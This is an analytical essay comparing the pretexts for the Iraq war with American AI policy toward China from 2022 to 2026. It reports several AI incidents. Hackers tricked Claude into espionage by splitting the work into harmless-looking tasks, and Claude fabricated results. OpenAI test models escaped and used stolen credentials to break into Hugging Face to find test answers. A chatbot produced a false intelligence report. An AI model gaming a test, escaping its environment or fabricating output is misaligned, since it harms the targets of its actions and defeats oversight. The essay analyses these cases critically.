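A pretext is a reason people give for something they would do anyway. Bush and his advisers almost certainly believed Iraq had the weapons, but they could still have used them as a pretext. Even Record, a severe critic of the war, thinks the White House probably believed its own warnings about nuclear weapons. According to Pollack, captured Iraqi officers told the Americans that their own units did not have the weapons but that another unit nearby did.

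There is less agreement on whether this belief moved them to war. George Tenet wrote in his memoir that he doubted the weapons were the principal cause, and pointed to ideology and "larger geostrategic calculations". Scott McClellan, later Bush's press secretary, thought the main aim was to spread democracy in the Middle East. Both were well placed to judge, but Tenet had an interest in playing down the importance of the estimate his agency had got wrong.

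Bush's fear of Iraqi weapons was probably real at the start. If he had stopped believing in the weapons in late 2001, he probably would have stopped, since it is hard to imagine him ordering a war plan against an Iraq he thought harmless. By March 2003, however, the policy no longer depended on the evidence for the weapons. The evidence for a nuclear programme had largely collapsed, and the invasion went ahead anyway.

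The two readings also fit different officials. The attacks gave Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld a chance to remove Saddam, which they had wanted to do for years. Bush and Rice had been willing to live with him until the attacks gave them a reason not to.

Even the long-standing advocates may have been sincere. Mazarr traces their outlook to the discovery in 1991 that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear bomb than the CIA had thought. They concluded that Saddam would always seek such weapons and hide them well, and that American intelligence tended to miss threats. When the agencies failed to prevent the attacks ten years later, the failure looked like confirmation to people with those beliefs, although Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks.

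Mazarr distinguishes this from groupthink, in which people suppress doubts to stay in the group. Members of a policy community may agree simply because they have held the same beliefs for years. They can mislead the public without lying, because they have little reason to check a report that matches what they expect. Feith's staff scrutinised the CIA's doubts about a link between al-Qaeda and Iraq but accepted the Prague meeting as fact.

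### What the explanations have in common

Most of these writers rely on the same four conditions, even when they disagree about motives:

- A proposal was ready. Regime change had been official policy since 1998, though nobody had settled on a workable way to achieve it.
- Its advocates held office. They could order plans, write to the president and raise Iraq in meetings about al-Qaeda. Harvey needs only a weaker form of this condition, a president who already thought Saddam dangerous.
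- People already distrusted the target. Saddam had invaded his neighbours, used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, so accusations against him needed little proof.
- The frame was broad enough to include it. A war against those who carried out the attacks would have left Iraq out, but a war on terror and hostile regimes with dangerous weapons did not.

The first three already existed in August 2001, when Iraq policy was stuck. The attacks made the fourth possible and gave Bush a public willing to accept a war. Most of the explanations also depend on officials having expected the war to be easy. A comparison with Iran and North Korea suggests why that mattered. Americans distrusted both governments, and Bush put both in the "axis of evil", but he invaded neither. Attacking either would have been far more dangerous than attacking Iraq, and their opponents in Washington had no law or plan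 for overthrowing them comparable to those for Iraq.

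## AI alarms about China and the policies attached to them, 2022 to 2026

For several years, American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has had ready-made proposals, well-placed advocates and a distrusted rival, much as Iraq policy did in August 2001. There has also been a series of alarms about China. This section examines whether officials and companies attached old proposals to the new problem each time, and how often that worked. None of the alarms involved harm close to that of the 9/11 attacks, so they are a poor guide to what Washington would do after a disaster.

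The AI models in these disputes are programs that companies train on vast amounts of text and other data. Training and running them takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. People in the field call these resources compute. The strongest models come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best chips.

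### Four proposals older than the alarms

On 7 October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of these export controls, traces the idea to researchers who feared that anyone might misuse AI and thought chips were the easiest part to restrict. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment, with China in mind. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of the officials behind the 2022 rules had earlier overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became one of the policy's best-known supporters.

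The case for building data centres and power stations faster is older still. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar programme of chips and electricity to stay ahead of China, and soon afterwards started a fund that invests in both. Biden opened federal land to data centres in January 2025, and President Donald Trump ordered faster permits that July.

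Schmidt's commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while two contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, cited China in pressing for more. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a strategy for an "AI-first" military. It required the services to start using new commercial models within 30 days of release and to write contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and banned the company as a "supply chain risk", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

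The fourth proposal was to limit regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

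The backers of these proposals are divided, and even those who say they want to beat China disagree about whether to sell it chips. Anthropic wants chip controls and also supports some regulation, while Nvidia has called the controls "misguided". By contrast, the advocates of regime change in Iraq shared one goal, though they disagreed about methods.

### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The episode involved no attack, and the only charge of wrongdoing came from OpenAI, which said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

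David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump "was right to rescind" Biden's executive order on AI safety. The Republican platform had promised to rescind the order six months before R1's release, and Trump did so on the day of the release, so Sacks was using R1 as a new argument for a decision his side had already made.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute, which was a reason to keep the chip controls. Critics saw DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. In March OpenAI sent the White House a list of policy requests that mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited the rivalry in support of every request, including those for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

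R1 cannot have been equally good evidence for all these policies. It was most relevant to chip controls, since it showed how much a Chinese company could do with limited hardware. But it was an imperfect test even of those controls, because DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on the H800, an Nvidia chip that was legal to sell in China until October 2023.

Trump responded by tightening the limits on chip sales to China and then reversing himself. In April 2025 his administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration let sales resume three months later. The reversal came after Trump met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and the government was to get a share of the revenue. That July the White House published an AI Action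 Plan that called for fewer regulations, faster construction and more military purchases. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before the markets panicked.

### The espionage report, November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. They got Claude to do this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The hackers tried about thirty targets and got into a small number. Claude also fabricated some results, at times reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

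Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It did not publish the technical evidence, and several security researchers complained that they could not check the claim. Companies often withhold such details to protect their methods. The charge was also plausible, because American officials had already blamed China for two large intrusions into communications networks and utilities. But outsiders had to trust a company that sells AI for cyber defence and campaigns for chip controls.

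In this report, Anthropic mainly recommended that defenders use AI too and share information about threats. It did not call for new measures against China. Some politicians called for regulation, and the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify. Chip controls would not have prevented the campaign, since the hackers were using an American model over the internet. On 8 December, less than four weeks after the report, Trump loosened those controls, saying Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

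### The copying accusations, 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against the company's terms of service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists the evidence: internet addresses, data about the requests, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies that had seen similar behaviour.

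This was more than Anthropic had disclosed about the hackers, though the evidence still came from its own records. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, backed the charge in a memo to federal agencies, writing that entities "principally based in China" were copying American models on an industrial scale. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai replied that the campaign reflected American unease about China's open models and was the start of a new round of technology controls.

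The records can show that someone collected Claude's answers in bulk, but they are much weaker evidence of how far China's progress depends on that practice. Kratsios himself argued that the abilities of copied models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic argued that large-scale copying makes the effect of chip controls harder to judge, according to the National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*. If a Chinese model is good because its makers copied an American one, its quality is not evidence that the controls have failed. That is reasonable as long as somebody checks how much of the model's ability came from copying. Without that check, no Chinese success could count against the controls, just as no failed search in Iraq could count against the claim that it had weapons.

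Congress moved quickly at first. Members introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to list the companies responsible and would authorise sanctions against them. Kratsios's memo was milder. In it, he promised to share information with American AI companies, help them defend themselves and explore ways of holding the copiers accountable. The memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

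In July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models. Officials considered ways to discourage companies from using Chinese AI, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions that month. The Commerce Department had already looked at blacklisting several Chinese developers in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials had still taken no punitive action by late November. A federal website was even using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the Chinese company of copying Anthropic's technology.

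### The report on Chinese open-weight models, November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their foreword compares the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Another House committee had warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

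The evidence that companies use Chinese models is good, because much of it came from the companies. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that the coding company Anysphere built its main model on one from Moonshot, a fact that became public only when an outside developer noticed it.

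The evidence of dependence is weaker. DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model but could drop most of the others almost at once. Airbnb runs its copies on American servers and pays Alibaba nothing. A downloaded model will keep working whatever Beijing decides, although its user may lose access to later versions. Moolenaar says some risk remains even on American servers, because a model may have hidden faults that ordinary tests miss.

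The chairmen's most serious warning concerns hacking. An American developer had found that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone could strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen also cited break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins show that such tools are in circulation, but the tool's origin does not establish who the attacker was.

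Keeping Qwen out of Airbnb's customer service would not stop a criminal from downloading Zhipu's model. Some of the chairmen's twelve recommendations, such as sharing information about threats, do address hacking. Others deal with suppliers, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

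Some of these policies predated the investigation. In June 2025, Moolenaar had introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, and a month later the White House had endorsed American open-weight models in its Action Plan. When the chairmen published their report, the administration was considering the milder step of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage that use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

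### Two alarms about American models

The government's first use of export controls on an AI model, as opposed to chips, was against an American company. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The next month Trump dropped a draft order that would have required companies to submit new models for a government safety review, after Sacks and others argued that a 90-day review would help China. In early June he signed a voluntary version with a 30-day review.

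Then researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including its own staff. The department lifted the order about two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help create a common scale for grading such breaches, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

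A hostile government could have used an unguarded Mythos against banks or power grids, but nationality was a crude test for deciding who could have access. The order shut out the foreign engineers who had helped build the models, and an American criminal could still exploit the same flaw. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an American official said the controls had been effective in "ensuring Anthropic worked with the administration". The administration had used a power that Congress granted for dealing with foreign buyers to put pressure on a domestic company. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours strict controls on China, complained that the administration was loosening them while using its harshest measures on Anthropic.

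Five weeks after the order, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that two of its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them with some of their safeguards turned down. The models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

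This alarm had no foreign culprit, and the proposals that followed were aimed at American companies. The next day Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing. These ideas also predated the alarm. SB 1047 had proposed requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, and California already required incident reports. Supporters of regulation used a policy window, as supporters of chip controls do.

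Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, doubts that a kill switch is the right remedy. She argues that OpenAI had turned off safeguards and built its test environment badly, and that these failures call for audits, liability and security standards. The break-in began with a model in internal use, and most existing rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. In August the administration told the leading companies that it would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. It exempted open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

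China came into the discussion anyway. Kimi K3 had appeared in the same month, and officials were talking about restricting Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) objected that OpenAI's models had run on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese AI would have made no difference. The attack also had a more direct connection to China. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate it, because American models refused requests that looked like hacking. Andrew Lohn of CSET concluded that the United States needed competitive open models of its own, a proposal that does address a problem Hugging Face had that week.

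### How companies use the race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, and three co-authors have traced how technology companies invoke a race with China, and the publication Transformer ran an account based on their research. They found that people had used the race to argue for all four of the standing proposals, and that those people often stood to gain. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". A group that Meta funds ran advertisements about Chinese competition, and the group's head cited that competition in arguing against state AI laws. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research group New America, says it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

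The researchers accept that some advocates are sincere. They have good evidence of what the companies said and what they stood to gain, but not of whether the companies' statements changed any votes. The Senate's 99–1 vote on state laws also shows that Sacks's remark is too strong. The argument apparently worked in May 2026, when Trump dropped the 90-day review. It can also be used to support opposite policies. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and a former official defended the use of Anthropic's blacklisted model by saying that giving it up would be "unilateral disarmament".

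Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes one version of the argument, that countries must give up safety rules to win. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes the three assumptions he says it depends on: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that going faster makes the country safer overall. Against the first, he notes that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

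That figure weakens the case for giving up lasting rules for a temporary lead. It would be less persuasive to people who expect AI to speed up its own development, because they think even a lead of a few months could be decisive. The strength of Abiri's second point also depends on the particular rule. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and a 90-day wait before each release would cost an AI company more than a duty to report accidents.

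### The case that the danger is real

A proposal can be right even if it is old and its backers profit from it. Supporters of chip controls point out that China is probably years behind in making advanced chips, though perhaps only six months behind in AI models. Chips are therefore what Chinese developers most lack, and the stakes are high if their next models can break into power grids. The Chinese military has also shown interest in the country's models. In a July 2026 tender for a cyber training facility, it required bidders to include DeepSeek.

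In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), the policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser grant that denying such models to rivals "deserves a fair hearing" but think it has failed. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening controls, which may have pushed Chinese developers to make cheaper models and give them away. They also note that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200, which a country pursuing AGI above all else would not have done.

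The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how fast China would have advanced with all the chips it wanted. Chinese companies also got around the controls by using data centres outside China, which received billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips over more than a year. Beijing discouraged purchases but did not end them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat without stopping them, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

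The argument for faster building also has a factual basis. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who think the spending boom endangers the economy, agree that China leads in generating power and extending its grid. Cheaper American compute would also help with one problem Garbarino and Moolenaar identified, that companies choose Chinese models because of the price. It would not have helped against the espionage campaign or the fraudulent accounts.

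### Chip controls tightened and loosened

The rules on chips became steadily stricter under Biden but have gone back and forth under Trump, so alarms about China have not always led to tougher measures.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More types of chip covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More equipment and many more Chinese companies covered | Tighter |
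| January 2025 | Limits on chip sales to most of the world, to stop resale to China | Tighter |
| April 2025 | H20 sales to China halted | Tighter |
| May 2025 | January's worldwide limits dropped | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips going to five countries and for overseas data centres serving Chinese companies | Tighter |

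Two of the three loosenings came within six months of R1, and the third began within weeks of the espionage report. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, though not every approval led to a sale. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military. The licensing programme was running in the same spring that the White House accused Chinese companies of copying on an industrial scale.

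The tightening of November 2026 fits Kingdon's model better. Huang resigned from Nvidia that month after reports of an affair with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed was under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but says it complies with the law. Within days the administration published the rule on overseas data centres, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes. In early 2025 the Commerce Department had promised to replace Biden's worldwide limits, but it had done nothing since. The scandal gave supporters of tighter controls a chance to close a real gap that they had long known about.

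Four days after the new rule, Bessent said that no further restrictions on chip sales were needed. Nvidia had by then voluntarily stopped shipping the H200 to China. Trump said that some of his officials wanted to be friendly with China and others wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Saddam Hussein had no comparable support in Washington in 2002, because after twelve years of sanctions few American companies had business in Iraq to lose. Nvidia, by contrast, had billions of dollars in sales at stake and a chief executive who could make its case to the president in person.

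## Testing intelligence about a rival's AI

Commercial ties may make a president cautious about punishing China, but they don't help anyone judge whether an accusation against it is true. In the spring of 2026, the American military nearly acted on a false one.

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

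An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as nuclear components, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after they checked the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

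One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is one person's opinion, since China might have only protested a boarding. All four sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going.

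### Where the ship and Iraq differ

Up to the last step, the episode resembles the mistakes over Iraq. It began with goods whose purpose was unclear, like the aluminium tubes. The chatbot merged several kinds of evidence into one answer, so a reader could not easily tell which evidence supported which part of the conclusion. The 2002 estimate had similarly combined old accounting gaps with pictures of trucks to conclude that Iraq had a chemical stockpile.

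Then the doubt disappeared from the text. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Editors had a similar effect in 2002 when they cut "we judge" from the summary. The second use of AI added no evidence, for the same reason that Curveball's later reports added none to his first.

Officials checked the claim about the ship's cargo before anyone acted on it. In 2002, by contrast, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency turned the idea down. The ship was an easier case because officials were checking one claim about one cargo and the intelligence behind it was available. No president had vouched for the claim in public, so nobody had to tell Congress or the United Nations that the government had changed its mind.

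One success should give little comfort, because outsiders cannot know how many reports written like this one went unchecked. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays officials' complaints that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. According to Schuler, no single standard exists for verifying what the tools produce.

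Earlier in the same war, in late February, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. These findings do not show that an AI model chose the school, but they do show that a military can have a correct warning and still miss it.

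Governments often promise to keep a person in charge of military AI, but Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, observes that the chatbot misled the military under direct human supervision. Psychological research suggests some reasons why supervision fails. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the results and followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, chatbots that flattered their users gave them false confidence and reinforced what they already believed. An analyst who already suspects a Chinese ship would be vulnerable to this. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* applies a similar concern to leaders deciding about nuclear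 weapons, whose understanding of events may depend on AI in sensors and intelligence systems far from the weapons.

### What outsiders can measure

A ship's cargo is much easier to check than the state of a rival's AI. Anyone with the right equipment can learn some of what Washington would want to know about China's AI, but some of it is out of reach even for spies.

| Question | What outsiders can measure | What they mostly cannot |
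|---|---|---|
| How capable are China's models? | Test scores of released models | Models that developers keep to themselves |
| How much compute does China have? | Licensed chip sales, known data centres and their power supply | Smuggled chips, and what any of the chips are doing |
| What does Beijing intend? | Published plans, budgets and speeches | Private aims, and how they might change |
| Who directed an attack? | Traces on the victim's computers | Who gave the order, or whether anyone did |

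Capability is the easiest to test, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. An American laboratory can download one and test it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. Nobody could test Iraq's weapons this way. An American developer discovered the hacking ability of Zhipu's model by testing it. But benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model trained with the tests in mind, and they can't be used to test a model that nobody has released. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, so a Chinese company or ministry could hold back a model too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a lead of roughly six months only as what officials believe.

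Chip counts are useful but incomplete. The Commerce Department knows how many Nvidia chips it has licensed for sale to Chinese companies, and analysts can estimate the output of China's own factories from their machinery. Smuggling and rented data centres abroad make the total uncertain. A bigger problem is that the same chips can answer shoppers' questions or train a new model. Satellite pictures may show a building's size and power lines, but not which of these tasks the chips inside are doing. The dispute over the tubes was similar, since both sides agreed that Iraq could have used them for centrifuges but disagreed about whether it meant to.

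### What China wants

Public evidence conflicts on whether China intends to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, cites two Beijing institutes devoted to AGI and Xi Jinping's statements that China must lead the world in AI by 2030. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a race to AGI powerful but misleading, and argues that Beijing is pursuing long-term development instead.

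Transformer has the more detailed evidence, most of it for the second view. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through industry and does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government has made no concerted attempt to centralise control of the country's compute, which a state programme to build AGI by American methods would need. The head of one of the two institutes in SCSP's memo doubts those methods and thinks real AGI will need a body. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean simply "general-purpose" AI, so its use in a title or slogan is poor evidence of a programme to build AGI. On the other side, the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

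The government's failure to centralise compute is the best of these signs, because it reflects what the government does, and centralisation would be hard to hide. But the policy could change, and the government's plans for 2026 are a weak guide to what it would do if its companies came close to success.

American officials have already had to deal with one confident claim about China's intent. From 2017 onwards, Sam Altman told them about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking government money for OpenAI, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026. When officials asked for his source, Altman answered, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. An official who investigated the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that the intelligence agencies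 found no evidence of such a project.

Futurism says the official concluded that Altman had made up the claim, which goes further than the official's quoted words. Altman may have heard an exaggerated version of China's published 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Even so, like the Iraqi exiles who brought stories to Washington, he stood to gain if officials believed him, but this time officials asked where the claim came from.

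### Who directed an AI-run attack

In an ordinary computer intrusion, investigators try to identify the hackers and then whoever employed them. If an AI system carried out most of the intrusion, they must also find out which model was used and who was running it. They can no longer assume that anyone intended the attack. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their software broke into other companies' networks during internal tests.

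The RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, has tested how this uncertainty would affect a government in exercises that simulate a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government can't retaliate against China while asking it to help shut down a runaway program. Exercises cannot predict what real officials would do, but this one shows that a government could not correct a wrong attribution simply by adding a second response later.

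The evidence available depends on how the attackers got their model. If they used one over the internet, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the model's owner has potentially very detailed records of their accounts and requests. In September 2026, Anthropic described how a user linked to Iran had used Claude to collect ship identifiers, search for satellite images and research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. Such records show what the user asked for, but the link to Iran is a further judgment. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that unless it shares the underlying data.

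If the attackers downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own machines, no company has any such records, and investigators have only the traces left on the victim's network. They will therefore tend to know most about attacks that use the big American services and least about those that use models anyone can download, many of which are Chinese. Using a Chinese model doesn't show that an attacker is Chinese, though it would be tempting to treat it as evidence.

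The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was easier to solve than most attacks would be, because OpenAI identified its own models as the source. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang would not admit responsibility. The FBI took about seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax letters case, but after an attack that crippled the power grid, a president would want an answer in days.

### The CNAS report on stopping China's AGI

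A wrong answer could have much worse consequences than new limits on chip sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks what Washington and Beijing might do.

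Stokes recommends that officials rehearse the decision to step in before China builds AGI, including when and how they would do it. He also proposes preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages from the body of the report on ways to intervene, including sabotage by infiltrators, cyberattacks, and bombing data centres with conventional weapons. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

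Wilkins's headline makes this sound more like a call for war than it is. Stokes wants the government to consider and plan for strikes, including strikes before China has AGI, but he warns that they would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French site Developpez.com puts that warning at the top of its article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Stokes also recommends talks with China and says that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community and may never be.

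The case for such planning is reasonable. If AGI did give China a lasting military advantage, Washington would want to have thought about its response beforehand. An exercise might also persuade officials that strikes would not work. At an online event in September, Stokes said that government agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. It is much better to ask that question early. Bush's advisers never settled it about Iraq.

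It is very hard to answer, however. Stokes himself says that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, meaning that there may be no single moment when a system crosses the line and no outward sign if it does. The agencies would have to rely on indirect warnings such as a surge in electricity use, the disappearance of leading scientists from public view, or a report from a spy. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that China is on the verge of AGI. Suppose too that the warning signs would appear in 90 per cent of such cases, and by mistake in 10 per cent of the others. If the signs appear, the chance that they are right is

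(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32 per cent.

About two alarms in three would be false. An official who already put the chance at 50 per cent would be 90 per cent sure after seeing the same signs. Officials' conclusions would therefore depend heavily on what they believed beforehand, so an unsupported story about a Chinese Manhattan Project can do harm years after someone tells it.

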